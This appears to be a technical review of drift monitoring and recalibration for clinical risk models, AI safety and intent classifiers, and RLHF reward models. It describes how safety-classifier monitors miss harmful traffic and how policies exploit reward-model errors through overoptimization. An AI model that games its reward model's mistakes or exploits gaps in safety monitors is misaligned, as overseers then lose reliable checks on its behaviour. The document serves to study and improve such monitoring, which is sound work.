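| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
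| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The septic shock example belongs in the last row. The model's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.60 because treatment brought high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's. A hospital that withdrew the model for poor discrimination would lose that benefit.

van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this casts new light on results like the 2021 test of Epic's model. It probably doesn't rescue the model. Hospitals were already treating many sepsis patients before any alert existed, so the table's assumptions don't hold. The old version also had an AUC as low as 0.65 in Wong and colleagues' study, where its own alerts were switched off. They themselves advise against using the table to evaluate new models, and offer it only for checking afterwards whether a model may have done harm.

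Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% survive. But if an analyst responds by recalibrating, the prediction drops to 20% and the case for withholding treatment looks stronger. Recalibration made treatment switch on and off in the sepsis example, but here it makes the mistake permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The excluded patients die, and the retrained model predicts a zero chance of survival for that group. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's data wouldn't show it, because none of them would have received ECMO.

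Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, under similar assumptions, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. Its predictions match each group's event rate both times, so the rates haven't changed and the model has helped nobody. This conclusion is less secure with more than two kinds of patient, because a model could help some patients and harm others with the same predicted risk, leaving their average event rate unchanged. Still, a sepsis model whose calibration doesn't change after the alerts go live deserves some suspicion.

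### Modelling the treatment

One remedy is to build a model that predicts the patient's risk under each available treatment. For the patients in the septic shock example, it would predict a 40% risk without early treatment and 20% with it. An analyst could then compare the outcomes of treated patients with the 20% prediction, find that it was right, and leave the model unchanged. Doctors would also see how much the treatment was likely to help, which matters more for their decision than the risk alone.

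Those two numbers are hard to learn. Doctors give antibiotics to patients who look ill, so in ordinary records the treated patients may do worse than the untreated ones, and a model that doesn't adjust for how ill they were would make antibiotics look dangerous. Balcarcel and colleagues say the best data come from randomised trials, which are often too small or not detailed enough. With ordinary records, the modeller has to assume that they contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, but they usually leave out a doctor's impression that a patient "looks bad".

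### Predicting and checking the untreated risk

A simpler model predicts only what would happen under standard care, as the TREWS sepsis system does. The hospital can then check it on patients who received no extra treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is valid. The AUC is misleading on untreated patients because they are mostly low-risk, but checking calibration can work because it compares patients with the same prediction.

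Checking the model on untreated patients works if, among patients with the same prediction, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to underlying risk. It can also work if doctors treat the sicker ones, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose the true risk at a given score is 40%, but only 30% among untreated patients. If the true risk rises to 50%, the untreated patients' risk rises to 40%, and the hospital can detect the ten-point change even though it never observes the true risk.

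The main objection is that doctors who trust the model leave few high-risk patients untreated, and these untreated patients are the ones most needed to check it. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the drift was largest among high-risk patients, detecting it took much longer than with doctors who ignored the model. The method also depends on doctors' habits staying the same so that the bias is constant, but doctors who suspect that the model has got worse may start relying more on their own judgement. In one simulation, this cut the method's power to detect the drift by 30%.

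### Withholding alerts at random

A hospital can avoid guessing how doctors choose whom to treat by randomly selecting some patients to go without a score. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggests updating the model on these patients. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) develops the idea and argues that the set must be created deliberately. Patients who received a score but went untreated can't be used instead, because someone decided not to treat them.

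The objection to withholding alerts is ethical, since the patients lose whatever benefit the alerts bring. In the septic shock example, if doctors would treat nobody without an alert, withholding alerts from 50 of the 1,000 patients would cause about 10 extra cases. It would also give an estimate of the untreated risk with a standard error of about seven percentage points, enough to distinguish 40% from 20%. Withholding them from 200 patients would halve the error and cause about 40 extra cases. Both totals are far below the 200 extra cases that followed the naive recalibration, but the patients without alerts still bear the added risk.

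Hospitals may also refuse to turn off alerts for a test. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

A cluster-randomised trial, which randomises whole wards or hospitals, answers the more important question of whether patients do better when doctors have the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this kind of trial the best test of safety. But such trials are expensive and can take years, and the model or the care around it may have changed by the end.

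### Monitors that allow for treatment

The last option is to leave care unchanged and correct for treatment in the statistics. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of doing this for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, with and without a follow-up appointment. The monitors are versions of the CUSUM chart, a method from factory quality control. They add up the model's errors over time and sound an alarm when the total passes a limit.

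One kind of monitor gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their type. If doctors book follow-up for 80% of patients of a certain type, each patient without it counts as five, to represent the four who got it as well. If doctors book follow-up for 99%, each patient without it counts as a hundred, and a single odd outcome can distort the result. This problem gets worse as the model improves and doctors follow it more closely. The hospital also needs a period of observation beforehand to learn how doctors respond to the predictions.

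Another kind of monitor needs no weights. It compares each patient's predicted outcome under the treatment they received with their actual outcome, and looks for any group in which the predictions are too extreme. In simulations, it was consistently the fastest of the methods that correct for treatment. A monitor that made no correction was the fastest of all when the whole population changed, but among the slowest in some other cases.

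Randomising treatment did not always help. It sped up detection when the drift affected patients with follow-up, because randomisation gave follow-up to more patients, but it slowed detection when the drift affected patients without follow-up. It made little difference to the monitor without weights, which Feng and colleagues considered a reasonable way to monitor the readmission model with ordinary hospital data.

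That monitor still depends on the records containing whatever guided the doctors' choices, which nobody can verify from the records alone. It can also sound an alarm because the model was poorly calibrated for some small group from the start, so a hospital may need to recalibrate the model before relying on the monitor.

Whichever method a hospital chooses, it should record which alerts doctors saw and what they did next. Balcarcel and colleagues note that when doctors follow a model's advice closely, the model may be succeeding even if it seems to be getting worse.

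For AI systems, whether withholding an intervention at random is justified depends on what users would lose. A company could send a small random share of questions to a slower reasoning model regardless of what its router recommends, and the main downside would be the extra computing time. Hiding a crisis banner from a random share of suicidal users would be much harder to justify, so the company would have to rely on methods whose assumptions it can't fully check.

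## Intent and safety classifiers: detecting drift without labels

A company that runs an intent classifier rarely learns what its users wanted, whereas a hospital that monitors a sepsis model eventually learns, with some complications, which patients had sepsis. If the classifier blocks a message, the user rephrases it or leaves. If the message goes through, the company usually can't see what the user does with the answer. The company can still watch the messages and the classifier's scores for signs of drift, though how much it can learn from them depends on what has changed.

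### A clinical model without a diagnosis

Otherwise, the two kinds of model work alike. Each turns an input into a probability, compares that probability with a threshold, and triggers an action. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats two systems as examples of the same problem: a moderation system that decides whether to block a comment, and a clinical model that either commits to a diagnosis or passes the case on.

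Sepsis has several competing definitions, but a hospital can compute each of them from its records. In contrast, Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, point out that safety has no agreed formal definition for language models, so in practice "unsafe" means whatever the deployed classifier flags, and by that standard the classifier can never be wrong. For their experiments, they had a language model judge each exchange against a written policy, and its labels matched human ones on 92% of one dataset and 93% of another. That agreement is good, but not good enough when harms are rare. If 1 in 100 messages is harmful and a judge mislabels 1% of the harmless ones, about half of the messages it labels harmful are harmless.

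A nurse and a poisoner can ask about a lethal dose in exactly the same words, so even a perfect reading of a message can't establish what its sender intends. At best, a classifier can estimate what share of the people who send that message mean harm, and that share can change while the message stays the same.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

Suppose a classifier was well calibrated when 1% of messages were harmful. Then an organised campaign ends and the figure drops to 0.2%, though the harmful messages that remain look like the earlier ones. This is a prevalence shift, which moves every correct log-odds by the same amount:

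logit(new probability) = logit(old score) + logit(new prevalence) − logit(old prevalence).

Here logit(0.002) is −6.21 and logit(0.01) is −4.60, so the company should subtract 1.62 from every log-odds, which cuts the odds to about a fifth. The correction moves a score of 0.50 from log-odds of 0 to −1.62, a probability of about 0.17.

| Classifier's score | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.08 |
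| 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.98 | 0.91 |

A filter that blocks at 0.90 would now block some messages that have a 36% chance of being harmless. To keep its original rule, the company would have to raise the threshold on the uncorrected score to about 0.98.

The correction doesn't remove errors the classifier already had. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which derives the same adjustment for medical classifiers, notes that an error keeps its size in log-odds but can grow or shrink as a probability. If the classifier had given 0.50 to messages whose true probability was 0.62, the corrected score would be 0.17 and the new true probability 0.24, so the error would shrink from 12 percentage points to 8.

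*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve harmful intent. A bank sorts customers' messages automatically and passes a message to a human if the model is less than 90% confident. Complaints are one message in ten until a service outage makes them four in ten. If we simplify to two categories, complaints and everything else, the odds of a complaint are now six times higher. A message that the model gives a 10% chance of being a complaint really has a 40% chance, but the bank automatically files it as something else. A message that the model gives a 60% chance of being a complaint really has a 90% chance, so the bank sends it to a human unnecessarily.

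### Estimating the prevalence without labels

The formula needs the new prevalence, which nobody has measured. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) describes two main ways to estimate it from unlabelled data.

One uses the classifier's known error rates. Suppose that, on old labelled data, it flagged 90% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones. If it now flags 2.18% of all traffic, the prevalence is

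(0.0218 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.2%.

When harms are rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, so a small change in the false-positive rate can greatly distort this estimate. If the false-positive rate had risen to 2.5%, the classifier would flag 2.67% of traffic, and the formula would give a prevalence of almost 0.8%, about four times the true value.

The other way is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from the old prevalence, corrects every score for the current estimate of the new one, and takes the average corrected score as the next estimate, repeating until the estimate stops changing. If a calibrated classifier's traffic hasn't changed, its average score already equals the old prevalence, so the estimate stays there. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, stress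 that the method assumes calibrated probabilities, which modern neural networks usually don't produce.

Iqbal and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by resampling five labelled datasets, two of them made up of requests to assistants, to change how common the categories were. Moderate shifts did little damage, mostly raising the expected calibration error (ECE) by less than 1.5 percentage points. On the two intent datasets, Jev held up about as well as a classifier trained for the task. One likely reason is that Jev was nearly always right about intents, and often very sure. A prevalence shift does most of its harm among uncertain cases, whereas subtracting 1.62 from the log-odds of a 99.9% prediction only lowers it to 99.5%.

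On hate speech, Jev was badly calibrated from the start. It gave a confidence of at least 90% to nearly half the test examples, and only 67% of those answers were correct. Under shift, its ECE was 0.271. The EM correction, which used no labels, reduced this to 0.254, while recalibrating Jev on labelled data from before the shift and then running EM reduced it to 0.071. Most of the error had nothing to do with the shift, so calibrating the classifier before release would have helped far more than tracking prevalence afterwards.

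In the same experiment, Jev and two similar models had never trained on the task, so EM had no training prevalence to start from. On average, the models gave hate speech a probability of 44% to 58%, although it made up only 31% of the data. Starting EM from the true 31% made calibration worse than doing nothing, because EM corrected for the models' bias as if it were a shift. Iqbal and colleagues got better results by starting EM from each model's own average prediction, which needs no labels.

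A correction that restores accuracy can leave many requests unanswered. Priye and colleagues studied a classifier that sorts requests into 150 intents and answers only when its confidence passes thresholds set to make 90% of its answers correct. Out-of-scope requests, which match none of the intents, made up 6.25% of the evaluation data. When the researchers raised that share to 30% and left the thresholds unchanged, only 75.3% of the answers were correct. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix, using the true shares, raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated shares, it answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of those answers were correct, below the 90% target.

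Some loss of coverage is unavoidable, since a request now needs a higher score to be classified reliably. The method probably added to the loss. The researchers matched the new mix by discarding old examples, and going from 6.25% to 30% this way removes about four-fifths of the data. With so few examples left, it is harder to show that a threshold meets the target, so the classifier has to abstain more often.

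### Watching the distribution of scores

All of this presupposes that someone has noticed a change. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a simple monitor that looks only at a classifier's scores. It keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed reference sample by means of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic:

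D = the largest value, over all x, of |share of recent scores up to x − share of reference scores up to x|.

If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest D in each, and took the 97th percentile.

The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, such as paraphrased requests, text in Singlish, and jailbreak prompts from public collections. In each run, the classifier scored 500 harmless prompts and then 300 from the changed set. A run was a success if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came after about 40 changed inputs on average. It came after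 24 for one small classifier on the jailbreak prompts, and after 94 for Llama Guard, a larger classifier from Meta, on Singlish. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, and all the failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream.

These figures measure how well the monitor detects changes in scores, not losses in accuracy. Leong's streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A perfect classifier would give the new prompts much higher scores, so the monitor would raise an alarm even though the classifier had made no errors. The monitor would also miss a drop in accuracy that left the distribution of scores unchanged.

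The switch was also far more abrupt than most real changes. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, the KS monitor detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when changed prompts reached 20% of traffic. Harmful requests are normally much rarer. If they rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, D can grow by at most 0.009, while chance alone often produces values above 0.1 in a window of 100 messages. Even with an unlimited reference sample, the window would need about 23,000 messages to reduce chance variation to the size of the signal. A large company would receive that many almost immediately, but a small one could take weeks.

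Charts that add up small deviations over time, like the CUSUM charts in the hospital readmission work, are better suited to detecting small changes. In Leong's simulation, CUSUM detected a 4% share of changed prompts after about 930 messages. However, on a realistic mixture of harmless traffic, one run produced false alarms on nearly every stream and another on only 6.6% of streams, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two results.

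### Confident mistakes

Simpler monitors work less well. A company could track the share of messages its classifier blocks, but, as Sandoval and Topcu observe, harmful messages that the classifier misses are counted as approved and don't change the number of blocks.

Average confidence can also mislead. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines a toxicity classifier whose inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Updating the language model can change the embeddings while the classifier stays the same. The researchers imitated this by adding random noise to the embeddings. The classifier's AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. It made 72% of its mistakes with confidence above 0.8. Confidence depends only on a text's distance from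 the classifier's boundary, and noise can push a text to the wrong side without bringing it any closer to the boundary.

The noise was probably more severe than the paper's figure suggests. The paper puts it at 2% of an embedding's length, but its formula for random noise adds that much to each of roughly 900 or 1,000 coordinates, so the noise as a whole is about 60% as long as the embedding. A real update might do much less damage, or a different kind. Still, a drop in confidence from 0.85 to 0.73 looks like a modest problem, and the company couldn't tell from the scores that its classifier had stopped working.

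Sandoval and Topcu tried to monitor accuracy more directly. They used labelled examples to train a small model that uses a safety classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong. The monitor then tracks these estimates without further labels and flags a rise in estimated errors. To test it, the researchers gradually mixed in requests from ten categories of harm that the small model hadn't trained on. The monitor detected all ten, typically when the new requests had reached 11.5% of traffic. A KS monitor on the classifier's scores also detected all ten, at 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in 90 clean streams, while Sandoval and Topcu's monitor raised 14.

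The internal state, then, had only a slight advantage as an alarm, but it was much more useful for finding individual mistakes. In 119 of 120 comparisons, the small model caught more of the harmful items the classifier had missed than a version that read only the classifier's score, because many of those items had confidently safe scores. The method requires access to the classifier's internals, so a company can't use it with most classifiers it rents from another company.

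### False alarms on real traffic

Leong first measured false-alarm rates on fairly uniform prompts, and they ranged from 2% to 9.5% per stream of 500 prompts, depending on the classifier. Real users also write code, stories and long conversations, so Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources and tested one classifier on the mixture. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The monitor correctly detected that the scores had changed, but the change was unimportant. Resetting the alarm threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

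Creative writing caused most of the false alarms. The classifier scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe. Leong removed those prompts before the test, but the remaining creative prompts still had unusual scores. A company that launches a storytelling feature should therefore expect an alarm even if its users' intentions haven't changed.

Classifiers' thresholds for blocking messages can be unreliable on data from a new source, just as hospitals can't safely copy each other's sepsis thresholds. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set several detectors' thresholds to flag a fixed share of harmless prompts from a curated dataset. On messages from real chatbot users, most of the detectors flagged far more harmless prompts than intended. The gap came from the difference between tidy, purpose-written instructions and what people actually type, not from the number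 of calibration examples. Thresholds set on one collection of real messages carried over better to another.

Setting the threshold on real messages brought the false positive rate back near the target, but the detectors then usually caught fewer harmful prompts. The earlier detection rates had depended on flagging more harmless messages than the target allowed.

When harm is rare, a company can reset a classifier's threshold without labels by treating all its traffic as harmless. If 1% of messages are harmful and the classifier flags 5% of all messages, it flags about 4% to 5% of the harmless ones. But if the company keeps resetting the threshold to flag 5% of messages, the flag rate won't rise even if harmful messages become more common.

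### What unlabelled data can reveal

Unlabelled data consist of inputs and the scores computed from them. A monitor can therefore only detect changes that alter the inputs.

A shift in the mix of cases changes a classifier's overall error rate, and a company can estimate the effect from old labels. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of fiction and 1% of everything else, and fiction grows from 5% to 40% of traffic. Counting each old fiction example eight times and every other example 0.63 times raises the expected error rate from 1.45% to 4.6%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind commonly assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. They also need the old data to resemble the new. Leong calculated the weights by training a second model to tell old prompts from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, the model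 separated them perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect.

A prevalence shift can look just like a case-mix shift, because it also changes the mix of inputs if harmful and harmless messages look different to the classifier. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 2% of harmless ones. Harmless fiction then grows from 1% to 5% of traffic, and the classifier flags 62% of it, as Leong's did with creative prompts. The overall flag rate rises by about 2.4 percentage points. A company that assumes a prevalence shift would conclude that harmful requests had risen from 1% to about 3.7% of traffic, and would raise every score of 0.50 to 0.79. The right response is to lower the scores for fiction. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can adapt a classifier to new data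 without assuming something about the kind of shift. The scores can't show which kind has occurred, though reading some of the flagged messages might.

A conditional shift can leave the inputs unchanged. Suppose that 1% of the people who ask about a lethal dose mean harm this year and 10% do next year, but people ask in the same words and equally often. Any statistic computed from the messages or their scores will be the same in both years. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a proof along these lines. Labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs are compatible with more than one set of new outcomes, and no method can be right about all of them, so a better classifier or a larger sample wouldn't help. In practice, when what people mean changes, what they write often changes too, and a monitor may detect that. But the size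 of the change in what they write doesn't show how much their intent has changed.

Priye and colleagues created a pure conditional shift by turning a share of their classifier's confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests. Reweighting couldn't help because the old and new inputs were identical. When 5% of these answers changed, new labels restored accuracy to 91.3%, but the classifier then answered only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, it could no longer meet its target on any requests, so it answered none.

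They also tested a monitor that had labels for 5% of traffic and needed them to detect any shift. Within 2,000 probes, it caught a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time. If the probes were ordinary requests, the monitor had seen about 100 labels, and a shift of that size would add only two or three errors among them.

A company that collects labels only after an alarm will therefore miss this kind of drift indefinitely. Sandoval and Topcu ran into the same problem when they introduced one category of harm after another and updated the monitor's baseline for normal traffic each time. In two of five sequences, a new category eventually arrived without raising an alarm. Without an alarm, they collected no labels, so they couldn't confirm whether the new traffic was doing any damage. Labeling a random sample of messages on a schedule, even when no monitor has raised an alarm, avoids this problem.

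## Reward models: scoring responses unlike those they were trained on

Unlike a safety classifier that reads only users' messages, a reward model also reads the policy's responses, so its inputs can change even when users send the same prompts and want the same things. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates changes in prompts from changes in responses by treating the input distribution as the product of a distribution of prompts and the policy's distribution of responses to each prompt. Some shift is inevitable because training is meant to change the policy's responses.

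### How training changes the responses

Developers typically collect preference data on responses from an early version of an assistant. From the first reinforcement learning update onward, the assistant's responses differ from the ones people judged. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this as a case-mix shift in the inputs to an imperfect model. This shift wouldn't affect a perfect reward model, but a real one learns the best fit to the early responses, which generally isn't the best fit to later ones, however many early responses people label.

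Replacing the policy changes the responses all at once, for example when a company builds its next assistant on a new language model but keeps the old reward model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that the responses in open preference datasets typically come from outdated or mismatched models. A reward model trained on these datasets may therefore already be out of date when it is first used.

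Training changes a policy in whatever way raises its score, so it also tends to favour responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. The shift in EuroSCORE's patients, by contrast, was not driven by their scores. Developers limit the damage by penalising the policy for moving away from the original one. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' responses differ. The policy with the highest average score after subtracting this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

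Suppose one kind of bad response makes up 1 in 1,000 of the original policy's responses, and the reward model scores it 0.5 points above all the others. With β at 0.05, the default in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, its odds under the optimal policy are higher by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and it makes up 96% of the responses. Training usually stops well short of that optimum. Still, an audit of the original responses could easily have missed the error because it affected so few of them.

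In overoptimization, the reward model's scores keep rising as the policy trains, while people's actual opinion of the responses improves for a while and then often gets worse (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). Asking people at every step would be expensive, so Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced a method that replaces people with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the training data for a smaller reward model, then scores the policy trained with the smaller one.

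### Unfamiliar responses and unfamiliar prompts

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues measured how unfamiliar inputs affect the accuracy and calibration of their reward model for scoring summaries. They machine-translated the prompts (the texts to summarise), the responses (the summaries) or both from English into French, Spanish and German.

| Translated | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
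| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts had little effect, and calibration improved slightly. Translating the responses did much more harm, lowering accuracy by almost seven points. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence barely changed, from about 87% on the English summaries to 86% on the translated ones. Unlike most of the clinical models, this one also got worse at ranking.

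To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Overconfidence was worst for moderately unfamiliar responses, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original summaries. This isn't reassuring, because a model can be well calibrated on garbled pairs just by giving each one about 50%. Results for the translated summaries were similar to those for summaries with about 15% of the words changed. A newly trained policy's responses are probably also moderately unfamiliar, since they are fluent and resemble the old ones.

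This was one small reward model on one task, and the translation software may have blurred some differences between summaries. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews later studies in which reward models were also less accurate on unfamiliar material, including harder problems, distant subjects and responses from a different language model. A reward model trained on mathematics carried over to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. Reward models can still be useful on unfamiliar problems. In another study, reward models trained on easy problems helped to choose answers to harder ones, beating a simple majority vote by 8 to 10%.

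A reward model's accuracy on familiar responses is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models with high accuracy on a standard dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own responses trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that, in seven of eight matched configurations, judges that gave only a verdict produced a better policy than judges that reasoned first. It concludes that higher accuracy on familiar data doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy. The two kinds of judge may react differently as the policy's responses change, which could explain the result, but the experiments didn't establish the cause.

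In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a bias that overoptimization might produce. They compared five reward models' scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Scores and ratings mostly agreed, but a few language models, all of which had gone through preference training, scored far higher than their ratings justified.

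### What recalibration can change

Recalibrating a reward model on new comparisons means fitting

P(people choose A) = sigmoid(a + b × (r_A − r_B)),

where A is the response that people see first. If B comes first instead, its probability is sigmoid(a − b × (r_A − r_B)). The two probabilities add up to 1 only if a is zero, so a measures nothing but a preference for whichever response comes first. If people choose the first of two equally good responses 55% of the time, a is 0.2. An analyst should estimate a, to keep the effect of position out of b, and then drop it. In the lung transplant study a new intercept did most of the work, but here it says nothing about the responses.

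A positive slope b doesn't change the ranking of responses, just as it didn't change the ranking of patients. A system that writes ten responses and shows the user the highest-scoring one would therefore still show the same one. On LeVine and colleagues' translated summaries, a suitable b would lower the model's average confidence from about 86% to 66%, but the model would still pick the wrong summary a third of the time.

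Scaling does matter when a developer combines the score with something else. Suppose response A gets 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while response B gets 2 and 2.5. If the developer adds the two scores, A wins by 5 to 4.5. If recalibration halves the helpfulness scores, B wins by 3.5 to 3. Scaling also matters when training includes a KL penalty. Halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, the weight on the penalty, so the policy stays closer to its original responses.

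Whether scaling affects training also depends on the algorithm. GRPO, a common one, collects a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If all the reward comes from one model, the division cancels the scaling factor b. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) left out the division so that a calibrated reward would keep its scale. *DDO-RM* (2026) points out that training methods that use the size of the scores are more sensitive to calibration than those that use only their order. Shrinking the scores can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that even a perfectly accurate reward model improves a policy slowly if its scores for the policy's responses barely vary.

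### Why comparisons can't set a cut-off

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the pairwise probabilities. The constant can be different for each prompt.

Suppose a company releases a response only if it scores above 3. Two responses to a tax question score 4 and 2, and two responses to a medical question score 1 and −1. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the formula gives the better response to each question an 88% chance of being preferred. But the company releases one tax response and no medical ones. Adding 3 to both medical scores would release the better one without changing the gap, so comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't show whether it should be released.

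To set the cut-off, the company needs people to judge single responses, for instance as acceptable or unacceptable. It can then fit P(acceptable) = sigmoid(a + b × r). The intercept a matters in this fit, but a single intercept can't correct offsets that differ from prompt to prompt. When Agnihotri and Kapoor put single scores from a strong reward model directly into the sigmoid, without fitting a and b, the resulting probabilities were about 90% for a set of answers of which only 47% were correct.

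The same ambiguity weakens a monitor that LeVine and colleagues proposed for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It computes −log(e^r_A + e^r_B), which depends on the overall level of the scores as well as the gap between them. Training on comparisons doesn't determine that level, so a retrained reward model could trigger the monitor without any change in its inputs. The monitor's AUC was 0.73 for translated responses and 0.63 for translated prompts.

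### Correcting for length

A correction can change the ranking if it uses information besides the score. Reward models often favour long responses, so an analyst might add length to the regression:

P(people choose A) = sigmoid(b × (r_A − r_B) + γ × (length_A − length_B)).

Suppose response A has 600 words and scores 3.0, and response B has 200 words and scores 2.4. Without a correction, A has a 65% chance of being preferred. If new comparisons show that the reward model gives 0.3 points too much for every extra 100 words, γ is −0.3 per 100 words. A is 400 words longer, so with b at 1, the corrected gap is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. A's chance falls to 35%, and B ranks first.

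*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the effect of length on scores without any labels. It uses local regression to fit a smooth curve of score against length across many responses. At each length, it fits a straight line to the responses of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. The resulting curve estimates the bias to subtract.

But people may prefer some of the extra length. If scores rise by 0.5 points per 100 words and people's choices justify 0.2 of that, only 0.3 is bias. Subtracting the full 0.5 would cut A's predicted chance of being preferred to 20%, whereas subtracting 0.3 would give 35%. Scores and lengths alone aren't enough to work out how much of the trend is justified, so it would be better to estimate γ from a sample of human comparisons, if the company can afford one.

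### Corrections and the labels they need

Nobody can list every feature that a reward model misjudges, so researchers have also tried broader corrections.

| Correction | New human labels | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the original comparisons | None | The original policy's probability of writing each response |
| Match Chatbot Arena ratings | None, but it reuses public votes | A rating for the language model that wrote the responses |
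| Learn from the reward model's own scores | None | A reward model that is already fairly accurate |
| Learn from new choices during training | Yes, throughout | A supply of people to make them |
| Calibrate a judge of correctness | None if an answer key exists | About 1,000 labelled answers |

### Reweighting the original comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues keep the original comparisons but give more weight to the ones that the current policy is more likely to produce. For responses A and B to the same prompt, the importance weight is

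w = π_new(A) × π_new(B) / (π_old(A) × π_old(B)),

where π(A) is a policy's probability of writing A. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write A and three times as likely to write B, that comparison counts six times. The researchers train the policy on 100,000 samples, retrain the reward model with the new weights, and repeat.

In summarisation experiments with a one-billion-parameter policy, a gold reward model scored the policy's summaries above reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three rounds of the method, compared with 62.9% after standard training on the same number of samples. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the figures were 70.4% for the method and 57.0% for standard training.

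Reweighting probably explains only part of this gain. The probabilities of whole responses differ so much that a few comparisons would dominate the training, so the researchers flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. That turns a weight of one million into 1.014, and even a weight of 10^100 into 1.26. Their method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which gives the policy more room to change. In one run of each version, standard training reached 59.6%, changing the penalty alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so the penalty change alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

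Importance weights also can't make up for responses that the old policy almost never produced. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that importance-weighted estimates of a policy's quality failed even when the effective sample size, the usual check, looked adequate. They attribute the failure to limited coverage.

### Matching public ratings

Zhu and colleagues correct a reward model that over-values a particular language model. Chatbot Arena's ratings convert into an expected win rate:

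P(O beats R) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating_R − rating_O) / 400)),

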